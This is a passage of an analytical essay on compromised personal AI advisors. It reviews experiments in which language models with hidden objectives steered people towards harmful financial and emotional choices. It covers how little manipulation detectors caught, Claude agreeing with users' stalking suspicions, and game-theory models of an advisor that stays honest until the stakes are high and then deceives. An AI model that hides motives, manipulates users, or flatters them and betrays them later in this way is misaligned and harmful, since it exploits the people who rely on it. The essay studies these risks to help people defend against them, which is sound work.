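| Money: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
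| Money: moved to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Money: found the assistant helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Money: mentioned signs of a hidden motive | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Emotions: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotions: moved to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Emotions: found the assistant helpful | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
| Emotions: mentioned signs of a hidden motive | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

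The preprint is inconsistent about the financial figures. Its results section gives the numbers above, but its abstract gives 35.8% for the neutral assistant and 62.3% for the one with a hidden objective. The effect is large either way, at about 33 points in the results section and about 26 in the abstract.

Giving the assistant a list of tactics did not change how many people moved to a harmful option. The list may have made the hidden motive easier to notice. In the financial situations, 28.9% of people mentioned signs of one when the assistant had the list, compared with 13.2% when it had only the objective. With about 40 people in each group, this difference could be chance. If it is real, anyone who wants to steer users would do better to give the model only an objective. The researchers did not ask about hidden motives, so some people may have had suspicions they did not mention.

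#### Ordering and defaults

Putting an option first appears to have little effect by itself, since it barely changed people's choices in the e-book experiment. A default is stronger in principle, because it also implies that the choice is normal and that refusing it takes effort. An advisor might tell the savings user that most people in her position choose the managed fund.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) included defaults of this kind in PUPPET, a collection of conversations between GPT-4o and 1,035 people in the United States and Britain. Each person picked an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with the model for five to ten exchanges. Before and after the conversation, they rated a related belief from 0 to 100, for example that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high. Four of the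 six versions of the model had a hidden incentive, either harmful or beneficial to the user, and used three tactics that the researchers' software picked at random. The other two were ordinary assistants.

People's ratings changed by about 16 points on average, counting changes in either direction. The median change was close to zero, so roughly as many people moved down as up, and the 16 points mostly measure how much ratings fluctuate. The clearer result is that the harmful incentives doubled the odds that someone moved towards the harmful belief (odds ratio 2.01). This is less than doubling the chance. If 30% of people would have moved that way otherwise, about 46% would do so with the harmful incentives. Shen and colleagues do not say which of the other versions they compared against.

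#### Framing

Framing means describing the same facts in a way that favours one choice. An advisor could truthfully tell the savings user either that a fund made money in eight of the last ten years or that it lost money in two of them. Framing was another of PUPPET's tactics, along with flattery, guilt and false urgency. Each conversation mixed three tactics and the results combine them all, so the doubled odds are the effect of all the tactics together.

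In the same data, framing seems hard to detect from the text. Shen and colleagues tested the conversations with four existing methods for finding manipulative language, using a language model as the judge. Most of the scores had no relation to how far people's beliefs moved. The exception was a general rating of how persuasive the conversation was, which correlated only weakly (0.14). Subtle steering could change someone's beliefs a lot without any of these methods detecting it.

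Jones and colleagues had a similar problem with statements that were technically true but misleading, which their human raters agreed on less than any other category. People were more likely to give in when the model made such statements, but in those cases it nearly always made false statements too.

#### Omission

Leaving something out may be the most useful method for an advisor trying to avoid being caught, because there is no false sentence for anyone to find. The evidence is mostly indirect. In the e-book experiment, readers were most likely to buy sponsored titles when the chatbot mentioned drawbacks of the other books, which suggests that true but one-sided information works. In Sabour and colleagues' financial situations, the assistant with the list of tactics used diversion in 23.1% of its messages. But none of these studies hid an option from some people and showed it to others,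 so the effect of omission alone is unmeasured. The closest figure comes from the flight simulator, where people with an aid missed 41% of the events that it did not mention.

#### False explanations

A wrong recommendation is easier to accept when it comes with a reason. In Experiment 3 by Jones and colleagues, some students saw only a one-line message naming the supposedly correct answer. The message persuaded 17% of them, while conversations persuaded 42%. But in the South Korean pension study, a short written rationale made no detectable difference. A conversation may be more persuasive than a written rationale because the advisor can answer the user's specific objections.

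In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed 205 people 40 exam-style questions each, together with an AI's answer and a short explanation. For 30 of the questions, the answer was wrong and a language model had written a plausible justification for it. People rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and gave their reason. When that reason was the explanation, they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones, with average ratings of 4.53 and 4.59.

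This result is less alarming than it looks. People who spotted a mistake would tend to cite their own knowledge as the reason, which removes them from the comparison. When people cited their own knowledge, wrong answers scored 4.47 and right answers 5.76. Across all questions, wrong answers scored about 0.4 points lower. The researchers had also discarded the explanations that seemed least trustworthy before the study began. They measured only self-reported trust, not decisions.

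On easy questions, wrong answers scored well below right ones (3.69 against 4.98), but on hard questions they scored slightly higher. Wrong answers also scored higher in business and management (5.07 against 4.56) and in medicine and health (5.10 against 4.76), but about a point lower in mathematics and law. Readers can find a gap in a logical argument by thinking it through, but not a false fact about a drug or a market. Money and health are also among the subjects people most often ask a personal advisor about.

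The most convincing explanations for wrong answers cited sources or statistics in a neutral tone, as an expert might. Asking an advisor for its sources is therefore a weak defence unless the user opens them.

Younger and less educated people distinguished less between right and wrong answers. Those aged 18 to 24 rated wrong answers only 0.14 points lower than right ones, while those over 65, a small group, rated them 1.07 points lower. People who trusted AI strongly before the study rated wrong answers much lower than right ones, but still trusted wrong answers more than other people did.

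#### Flattery and emotional pressure

The evidence about flattery conflicts. Jones and colleagues used a language model to label the tactics in 3,563 conversations, and flattery was most closely associated with success. When the advisor's opening message contained flattery, the odds that the person ended up agreeing were about 2.5 times as high, after allowing for what the person had just written. Acknowledging the other person's point and appealing to authority were associated with failure. Fan and colleagues, by contrast, found that flattering explanations earned less trust than neutral ones and that citations earned more.

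The two studies measured different things, which may explain the conflict. Fan and colleagues assigned a tone to each explanation and asked people how much they trusted it, and readers may mark down obvious flattery when asked to judge it. In the conversations, the model chose when to use each tactic. It may have flattered people who already seemed willing to agree and appealed to authority when it was losing the argument, in which case neither tactic caused the outcome. Controlling for the person's first message only partly solves this problem. Flattery may well work better in conversation than in explanations people are asked to rate, but only an experiment that randomly assigned it during a conversation could settle this.

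Emotional pressure in Sabour and colleagues' experiment was mostly pleasant. When the assistant with the list of tactics discussed emotional problems, 45.8% of its messages tried to make the person feel good, and only 5.1% used guilt. In the financial situations it used more diversion, justification and urgency, although urgency never exceeded 3% of messages. A user watching for threats and hard selling would therefore be watching for the wrong signs. The assistant without the list swayed just as many people, so these percentages describe how often the model used each tactic but not which tactics worked.

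People with lower self-esteem were more likely to move towards a harmful financial option. An advisor that has advised someone for a year could easily tell whether they have low self-esteem.

### Reasons to think people are harder to steer

Many people dislike taking advice from machines. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this algorithm aversion in 2015. In their experiments, people could stake a bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Those who had watched the model forecast were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. People seemed to forgive a person's mistakes more easily than a machine's.

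Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found nearly the opposite in 2019. In their studies, people gave more weight to the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm, which the researchers called algorithm appreciation. The two findings are compatible if people start with a good opinion of machines and lose it when they see them fail. Experiment 4 by Jones and colleagues is consistent with this explanation. In the fifth conversation, the half-right model persuaded 35 percentage points fewer people than the always-right one. For human advisors the drop was 6 points, which may be due to chance.

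Algorithm aversion protects people from an incompetent advisor, but it depends on errors they can see, and a competent advisor that steers its user towards an expensive fund makes none. Aversion reduced even a bad model's persuasiveness only to about that of a good human. The model that was right half the time still won 55% of its final conversations, compared with 51% for humans who were always right.

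A more general objection is that people are stubborn. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are much less gullible than commonly thought, and that they check what they hear against what they already believe and how far they trust the speaker. Some persuasion research supports him. Jones and colleagues note that studies of persuasion by language models usually find changes of 5 to 15 points on a 100-point scale. Their own experiments found changes of up to 48 points in the first two, 61 in the third and 82 in the fourth. PUPPET's median change was near zero. In an experiment on multi-turn advice, people preferred an AI's advice to a human's but did not change their behavior when money was at stake.

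Part of the gap comes from the subject matter. Most persuasion studies use political and social issues, on which people have had years to form a view and may have friends who share it. Few people have strong feelings about which way a helium balloon moves in an accelerating car. Sabour and colleagues found a similar difference within their study, where people kept a good initial choice 29.9% of the time in emotional situations but only 12.6% in financial ones. The savings user's question is probably more like the balloon question than one about abortion or immigration, because she knows little about funds and has no loyalty to any of them. The small effects in political studies are therefore only mildly reassuring about financial advice.

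### Which way the experiments are biased

These experiments probably overstate how often people follow bad advice, because the participants had little at stake. Jones and colleagues did not pay people for correct answers, Sabour and colleagues used imaginary situations, and the people who followed bad security advice were configuring a computer that wasn't theirs. Someone with £40,000 at risk has more reason to think carefully about the advice. The fund experiment paid people for good choices, though only pennies, and still found large effects.

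The ban on outside help skews the results in the same direction. Jones and colleagues told their participants not to search for answers, and excluded those who admitted doing so. At home, the savings user can ring her bank. But many people don't check, and if she asks the same advisor for a second opinion, she is no better off than the participants were.

Timing also makes the results look stronger than they are. All of these studies measured people's views right after the conversation, before they had slept on it or talked to anyone. Some of the effect presumably fades, which matters a great deal for beliefs but less for a transfer the user can make immediately.

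Having the advisor disagree every time in the final conversation also raises the figures, because people who already agree with the advisor can't switch to its answer. Choosing the question people were least sure about raises them too, although Experiment 3 used the question they were most sure about and nearly half still gave in to the always-wrong advisor.

Other features of these studies make their results too low. Researchers have to protect their participants, so Shen and colleagues avoided high-stakes topics, and Sabour and colleagues screened out people whose physical or mental health might make them vulnerable. The people most at risk from a manipulative advisor are therefore missing from the data. Jones and colleagues also assigned their advisor its positions, some of which were very hard to defend. On one question about a sourdough starter, GPT-4.5 admitted the truth in 54% of the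 conversations in which it was supposed to argue for the falsehood. A real compromised advisor could answer such questions honestly and lie only when the lie is easy to defend.

Newer models may also be better at persuading people of false claims. In the first three experiments, GPT-4.5 sometimes abandoned a false position, most often when the participant disagreed with it. GPT-5, which is now more than a year old, never did so in 702 conversations, though the researchers had by then removed the questions that caused most of the trouble. It also flattered people much less, so something other than flattery may have made it more persuasive.

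The experiments could understate or overstate the danger of a personal advisor. Participants talked to a stranger's chatbot for a few minutes, whereas a personal advisor has months or years of shared history and knows what its user is afraid of. That history may increase trust, although Jones and colleagues found that trust was already high in the first conversation and rose little afterwards, which leaves less room for history to matter. A long history might also give a user more chances to catch the advisor in a mistake about something she knows well, such as her own job. Five conversations in a single session can't show which effect is larger.

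## What delegation does to independent judgement

People who keep a personal advisor for years can gradually move into delegation, which means letting the advisor judge or act for them instead of only informing their decisions.

Suppose the woman with £40,000 has asked her advisor about every money question for three years. At first she formed an opinion before asking, but now she asks first. She no longer compares interest rates herself, so she has forgotten what a good one looks like. She has stopped reading the money pages and stopped ringing her brother, who used to argue with her. She also feels unqualified to disagree with something that knows so much more than she does.

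The user has lost the habit of forming a view before asking, practice in judging for herself, other sources and people to consult, and the sense that she is entitled to disagree. Even an honest advisor can cause all of these losses, and they may do her little harm while it stays honest. But she can no longer judge what the advisor tells her, which leaves her vulnerable if someone later hijacks or steers it.

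### Bainbridge's irony

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge studied the operators of industrial plants. Her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" describes how engineers automate a process because a machine controls it better than a person does, then leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. To notice a failure, the operator has to know what the machine should be doing. She also needs more skill than an ordinary manual operator, because something unusual has probably happened when she has to run the plant by hand. Yet skill fades without use, and watching a machine gives her no practice. Bainbridge concluded that automation increases the need for training, and that the most reliable systems may require the most training because their operators hardly ever step in.

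She also pointed out that the early automated plants depended on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have that experience. Many of today's users resemble those early operators, because they learned to compare savings accounts or read a contract before they had an AI advisor.

Her argument applies to a personal advisor, though the advisor's user is worse off than a plant operator in two respects. A failing plant usually sets off an alarm or shows an odd reading on a gauge, but a compromised advisor's advice looks like its usual advice, so the user has to judge the content. Plant operators can also practise in simulators, and the user seeking savings advice has no equivalent.

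### Asking before thinking

The savings user can check advice more easily if she has already formed her own view. If she thinks she should move £10,000 and the advisor recommends £40,000, the difference gives her a reason to ask why. If she had no figure in mind, she would have nothing to compare the recommendation with.

Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026) defines cognitive surrender as adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. It distinguishes this from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over a defined task, such as a sum, but keeps control of the reasoning. The savings user is offloading if she asks her advisor to work out the fees on five funds, but surrendering if she asks which fund to buy and buys it without much scrutiny. Automation bias refers to errors in particular decisions, whereas Shaw and Nave describe a broader habit of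 dependence.

The experiments used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people immediately think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. In the first experiment, 359 people answered seven such questions, and about two thirds of them had a ChatGPT window on the page that they were free to ignore. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting wrong one to others, with a short explanation either way. A later experiment paid some people 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them after each question whether they had got it right.

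| Share of questions answered correctly | Without AI | AI gave the right answer | AI gave the wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Later experiment, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Later experiment, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

People in the first experiment consulted the assistant on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong ones 80% of the time. They were also more confident, averaging 77 out of 100 compared with 65 for people without the assistant, although about half of the assistant's answers were wrong.

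The 80% figure overstates how many people surrendered. The wrong answers were ones people often reach unaided, and people without the assistant got 54% of the questions wrong. Some of those who followed it had probably already thought of ten cents and took the chat as confirmation. Shaw and Nave count every such case as surrender, which gives a rate of 73% across their experiments. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence because it compares people with and without the assistant.

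The bonus and feedback raised the share of people who rejected wrong advice from 20% to 42%. More than half still went along with the wrong answer, even though they learned within seconds whether they had been right. A limit of 30 seconds per question lowered accuracy but did not reliably change how often people followed the assistant.

Seven puzzles in one session can't show that anyone loses a habit. Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports Shaw and Nave's view that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do, which is a very large claim to base on those puzzles. Another experiment points the same way, though. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice is wrong and people are rewarded for accuracy. People who admit that they don't know have a reason to keep looking, so an advisor that makes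 them less willing to admit it may also make them stop looking.

### Losing practice

The best evidence on fading skill comes from doctors who perform colonoscopies. Some use software that marks suspected growths on the live video of the bowel. Clinics judge these doctors by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

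Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI software for detecting polyps during colonoscopy. They compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before and the three months after it arrived. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skill this way. It also notes that the Polish study was not randomised and covered only a few months in one country, and that a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall.

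A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before the doctors had the AI software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

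| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 with fewer than 1,000 colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the software. Their later detection rate of 36.3% was higher than at the start, but the gain almost disappears once the analysis accounts for which doctor did each examination. The three who had found the fewest polyps at the start did only 56 of the group's 476 examinations in the last phase, which raised the average. Of the 13 doctors, six did worse at the end than at the start, five did better and two stayed the same.

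Pedersen and colleagues attribute the conflict to timing. The Polish doctors worked without the software on some days while using it on others, whereas the Norwegians had given it up. If this explanation is right, the loss may be a habit of looking less actively that wears off once doctors stop using the software. The Norwegian trial also has weaknesses, since it used polyp size in place of laboratory results, and the less experienced doctors' patients in the last phase were older and more often had symptoms. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a moderate loss to a small gain. A temporary effect would still matter to the savings user, who has no plans to give up her advisor and would have to judge its advice while using it.

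People can also do worse without AI after using it only briefly. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes a reading comprehension experiment with 168 people, half of whom had an AI to help them until the researchers removed it. On the last three questions, which everyone answered without AI, the people who had used it solved 76% and the others 89%. The AI group also skipped more questions than the others, who skipped about 1%. Earlier experiments with maths problems produced the same pattern. One session is too short for people to lose their reading skills, so the AI group had probably lost patience more than skill. The gap is four tenths of a question per person, and frustration at suddenly losing help may account for some of it.

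*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that generative AI led students to spend less time on maths problems and learn less from them. Calculators, spreadsheets and search engines also made such work faster, but without the same decline in what students retained. The paper uses Shaw and Nave's distinction to explain the difference, since a calculator does the sum but a chatbot can also do the reasoning. This explanation is an inference from the pattern of results, which varied with the students' age and supervision.

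### What people hand over in real conversations

Laboratory studies can't show whether people stop arguing with an assistant or drop their friends. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for signs of both in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude, when they wrote the paper.

Under one definition, a person is situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. The example given is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might leave her believing that the forest is scrubland, or pressure her into ranking economic needs above wildlife. It might also write a public comment in her name that does not express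 her position.

It is seldom possible to tell from a transcript what a person really values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes. A visit to the doctor has this potential too, because the doctor controls both the treatment and the patient's understanding of it. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a more capable one graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of the grades were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient test when there are only four levels.

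| Finding | Share of conversations |
| --- | --- |
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements, or actions | 0.01% to 0.1% each |
| Signs that the user had adopted false beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | about 0.3% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
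| The same, healthcare and wellness | about 5% |
| The same, software development | under 1% |

Severe cases are rare, at fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but on a service with 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would still be 76,000. The number of people affected is unknown, because Sharma and colleagues could not follow anyone from one conversation to the next. If severe cases were spread evenly across users, a person with 500 conversations a year would have about a 32% chance of at least one. More likely, a small group accounts for most of them and is affected much more seriously.

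In conversations that could distort users' beliefs, Claude seldom invented facts and more often agreed too readily. When some users suspected that relatives or government agencies were stalking them, Claude treated ordinary events as proof, and the suspicions grew. Some users acted on such beliefs by ending relationships, sending confrontational messages or cancelling subscriptions, and most of them expressed continued belief and no regret. Others sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, and regretted it immediately because the words did not sound like them. The paper illustrates this regret with phrases such as "it wasn't me", which were written by a language model and are not users' exact words.

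Sharma and colleagues use the term "authority projection" for users treating the assistant as an authority above themselves. This is the nearest evidence that people stop feeling entitled to disagree. Most of these users cast Claude as an expert or mentor, but it was also fairly common for them to address it as "Master" and ask its permission for everyday decisions. Users who asked for moral verdicts, for example on whether a partner was abusive, hardly ever disputed the answer. Severe authority projection was much rarer than severe vulnerability. The count is rough because the grader wrongly flagged some conversations in which the user made Claude submit to them.

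Some users also seem to lose contact with other people. Among 3,850 conversations that showed moderate or severe dependence, about a quarter came from users whose other support was absent, estranged or explicitly rejected. Some dismissed therapy or family as useless. We can't tell from one conversation whether the dependence or the isolation came first, since lonely people have more reason to rely on an assistant. The effect on the savings user's judgement would be the same either way, because nobody would be left to tell her that the fund looks expensive.

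The problem may be growing. Sharma and colleagues also graded more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards personal topics can't fully explain the increase. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but the rise was gradual, and the researchers do not attribute it to any model. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Personal conversations may also make up more of the rated sample because models make fewer basic errors for users to complain about.

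Users rated conversations with disempowerment potential more favourably than the average conversation. Ratings were above average even when users had adopted false beliefs, but well below average when users had acted against their values, which they often noticed. This pattern is consistent with an approval loop. But when the researchers used 360 invented prompts to test a model that Anthropic uses to score answers in training, its scores did not strongly favour or penalise disempowering answers.

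The study's main weakness is that nobody interviewed the users. Harm came to light only if someone returned to the same conversation and mentioned it, so the figures for actual distortion are probably too low. The figures for potential distortion may overstate the problem, because people also ask friends whether to leave a partner, and the study has no comparison group of such conversations. The results also cover only one company's assistant, and that company's own models did the grading. Still, the study is the best evidence available on what people delegate to AI outside a laboratory, and it probably describes an assistant that nobody had hijacked.

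### When delegation is wise

People delegate judgement all the time, and often they should. A patient who argued with every prescription would be worse off. Sharma and colleagues accept this, and in their view a lost skill disempowers a person only if she needed it to see the world accurately, judge by her own values or act on them. Someone who has satellite navigation and can no longer navigate by the stars is not disempowered in this sense.

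Shaw and Nave also say that surrender can be rational when the AI is better at the task, and their numbers support the point more strongly than their conclusions do. Let a be a person's accuracy alone, r her accuracy when the assistant is right, and w her accuracy when it is wrong. Access to the assistant helps on average if it is right more often than

(a − w) / (r − w)

In the first experiment, the accuracy above which an assistant helps more than it hurts is (45.8 − 31.5) / (71.0 − 31.5), or about 36%. People therefore did better with an assistant that was wrong half the time than with none. With the bonus and feedback, the threshold rises to about 53%, because people who try hard do well alone and have less to gain. Current assistants are far above both thresholds on puzzles like these.

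Doctors can also gain from delegation. In a Danish trial of 795 patients, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, doctors found adenomas in 59.1% of examinations with the software and 46.6% without it. A clinic that always has the software running might accept some loss of unaided skill in return for better detection. However, the experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing from their software.

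The defence works best where something other than the user's own judgement will expose a failure. A driver whose navigation is wrong ends up in the wrong street. A patient can't assess a diagnosis, but doctors have licences to lose, a duty to act in the patient's interest and colleagues who can give a second opinion. The savings user has few such safeguards. A poor fund looks much like a good one for years, and if she has stopped ringing her brother, she has nobody else to ask.

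The calculation also assumes that the wrong answers fall at random, but a compromised advisor could be right about hundreds of small questions and wrong about the £40,000. She can safely forget how to work out compound interest, because any calculator will do it for her, but to recognise bad advice she would need to remember what a normal fee is and that she dislikes risk. All of this knowledge fades in the same way, and she gets no warning of which part she will need.

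### Uses that strengthen judgement

Some people's judgement improves when they work with AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with detection software did better in their later colonoscopies than doctors who had trained conventionally. The study looked back at the records of only six doctors, so it is weak evidence, but the mechanism is plausible. When the software marks a growth that a trainee has missed, she can learn what she overlooked.

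Conversation with an AI can also correct mistaken beliefs. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in 2024 that people who discussed a conspiracy theory they believed in with GPT-4 Turbo became about 20% less confident in it, and that the effect lasted at least two months. They also became somewhat less inclined to believe other conspiracy theories. That model had been instructed to argue against the users' beliefs, whereas Claude agreed with the users who thought their relatives were stalking them.

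In these cases people already had a view, or were forming one, when the AI challenged it. An advisor could help the savings user form a view first by asking how much she would move before giving its own figure. Sharma and colleagues suggest a related practice, in which the assistant periodically asks users to reflect. Answering first would help her keep a view of her own, but it would protect her less against a compromised advisor, which could use her figure to work out how far it had to push her.

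## Why a good record does not prove an advisor loyal

After three years, the woman with £40,000 in savings has an argument for following her advisor without checking. It has nearly always been right about broadband contracts, a leaking boiler and hundreds of other small matters. That record is good evidence of competence but much weaker evidence of loyalty, because a disloyal advisor also has reasons to be right about small matters.

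### Updating on the record

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence comes in, and it is easiest to use with odds. If she thinks there is a 1% chance that her advisor is compromised, the odds are 1 to 99. Then

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the advisor is compromised, divided by its probability if the advisor is loyal. Suppose a user's bank calls to say that the fund her advisor recommended is on a fraud warning list, and that such a call is 200 times as likely if the advisor is compromised as if it is loyal. If she started with a 1% chance that the advisor was compromised, the call raises the odds from 1:99 to 200:99, a chance of about 67%. If she started at one in 10,000, the same call raises the chance to only about 2%.

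If she had started at zero, the odds after the call would be 0 × 200, which is still zero, and neither a second call nor a public confession by the provider would change that. The statistician Dennis Lindley named the principle that nobody should start at zero "Cromwell's rule", after a letter in which Oliver Cromwell begged the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken. Statistics How To's *Cromwell's Rule* quotes Lindley's advice to leave a little probability even for "the moon being made of green cheese". Starting with a 100% chance of loyalty is the same mistake, because it leaves no chance of compromise. Few people would write down a zero, but someone who has never considered that her advisor might be compromised will take the bank's call for an error or a scam, which will seem sensible to her because scammers do imitate banks.

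Now take the record itself. Suppose that loyal and hostile advisors are both right on 95% of small questions, and that hers has been right on 190 out of 200. The likelihood ratio is

(0.95¹⁹⁰ × 0.05¹⁰) / (0.95¹⁹⁰ × 0.05¹⁰) = 1

The odds that the advisor is compromised stay at 1 to 99, even after 2,000 questions. Yet the same record is overwhelming evidence of competence, favouring an advisor that is right 95% of the time over one that is right only 60% of the time by more than 10²⁸ to 1. The user might easily mistake some of this for evidence of loyalty.

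In *Good Lies*, Pavesi and Scotti (2017) model experts who differ in both ability and integrity. When concern for their reputations leads both biased and unbiased experts to report truthfully, the client learns how able her expert is but not whether the expert is biased. Pavesi and Scotti conclude that a client can be better off if biased experts sometimes lie early on, because she can then detect and replace them before the most important decisions.

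### Sobel's friend and enemy

A hostile advisor might behave well for years and then stop. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) gives the classic account of why. In its model, a person has to decide whether to trust an advisor who is either a friend, who wants what she wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. She doesn't know which. In each round the advisor knows something she doesn't and gives her advice, she acts on it, and she then finds out whether it was true. Some rounds matter more than others. The friend always tells the truth, so the question is what the enemy does.

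The way to solve such a game is to start at the end. In the last round the enemy has no future to protect, so it deceives her if she still trusts it. In any earlier round, a lie brings a gain now, but she will discover it and stop listening. The enemy therefore compares the two and lies when

gain from deceiving now > expected gain from being trusted later

Suppose the savings user asks about a £300 phone contract, then a £2,000 boiler, then her £40,000. An enemy that cheats her on the phone contract makes at most £300 and loses its chance at the rest. Honest advice on the first two questions costs it at most £2,300 and keeps her trust for the third, so it is honest while the stakes are low and deceives her about the savings. How high the stakes must be before it deceives her depends on what is still to come. If she were going to inherit £200,000 next year, a personal advisor would probably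 know, and an enemy might then give her excellent advice about the £40,000 as well.

The abstract of Sobel's paper takes a more positive view than this example, presenting reputation as a reason long relationships can work without binding contracts. The enemy's good advice does benefit the user, who gets the right phone and the right boiler. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) write that in the later literature, early trust-building typically comes before exploitation, which then destroys the trust. In their own model, a spy leaves stolen information unused for a while so that the target believes it isn't being spied on and acts more openly.

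How much a good record should reassure her depends on how patient enemies are. If every enemy waits for the savings question, each earlier honest answer has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it doesn't change the odds that her advisor is an enemy. But if an enemy has a 20% chance of betraying her on each middling question, and she always finds out, each honest answer multiplies those odds by 0.8. Ten honest answers would cut them from 1:99 to about 1:920. A good record is therefore useful evidence if it covers questions where an enemy had something to gain, but not if it covers only questions like recipes.

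A hostile advisor can deceive its user more easily in real markets, because she may never find out that it lied. Benabou and Laroque's *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (1992) extends Sobel's model to advisors whose own information is imperfect. Honest advisors then make mistakes too, so a dishonest one can manipulate people repeatedly without their ever being sure of it. Suppose a loyal advisor's fund tips do badly 40% of the time and a hostile advisor's 60%. Each bad result multiplies the odds of hostility by 1.5, and each good one divides them by 1.5. If the user starts with odds of 1 to 99 that her advisor is hostile, and it is, the odds would take about 57 tips on average to reach even. That is more funds than most people buy in a lifetime.

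### Which way the advice points

Whom an advisor's recommendations favour may matter more than whether they turned out to be right. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, studied a bad advisor who always wants the same thing, such as a financial advisor trying to offload surplus stock. In the last round of his model, where reputation no longer matters, a good advisor recommends buying about half the time and a bad one always does. A recommendation to buy therefore doubles the odds that the advisor is bad, before anyone knows how the investment performs. Five such recommendations in a row from an advisor who never worried about reputation would raise the chance that the advisor is bad from 1% to about 24%.

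*Deceived while Rational?* (Crawford, 2019) cites the American regulator's complaint against Henry Blodget, an analyst at the bank Merrill Lynch during the technology bubble. Blodget rated stocks from 1 (buy) to 5 (sell), and investors could have seen from his public ratings that he gave no internet stock a 4 or a 5 between 1999 and 2001. While Merrill was seeking business from a marketing firm called LifeMinders, he rated its stock 2 for the short run and 1 for the long run, and he kept that rating as the price fell from $22.69 to between $3 and $5. In emails to colleagues, which investors could not have seen, he described the stock in obscene terms. He later received a lifetime ban from the industry and millions of dollars in fines.

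Judging advisors this way may lead loyal ones to give worse advice. In Morris's model, a good advisor who cares enough about future influence will avoid the recommendation a biased one would make, even when it is correct. If this effect is strong enough, the advice carries no information. For example, a loyal bank chatbot might recommend a worse fund to look impartial, even though the bank's own fund was the cheapest.

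Crawford's main point is that deception often works in the real world, though the theory predicts it shouldn't. In equilibrium, people ignore messages from someone whose interests they know to be opposed to theirs. The savings user is probably less careful than Sobel's client, since people in experiments who got no feedback followed an advisor who was always wrong as readily as one who was always right.

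### When a check pays

If the record can't settle the matter, she can pay for an independent check. Let c be the chance that the advisor is compromised and is deceiving her on this question, L the loss if she follows the bad advice, d the chance that the check catches it, and k the cost of the check. Without a check, her expected loss is c × L. With one, she pays k and still loses L when the advice is bad and the check misses it, so her expected cost is k + c × (1 − d) × L. The second is smaller when

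c × L × d > k

Suppose there is a 1% chance that her advisor is deceiving her into a fraudulent fund that would take all £40,000. An hour with an independent financial adviser costs £150 and would catch half of such cases. The check is worth 1% × £40,000 × 0.5 = £200, only £50 more than it costs, so she should pay for it. It would no longer pay for itself if the chance of deception were below 0.75% or the possible loss were below £30,000.

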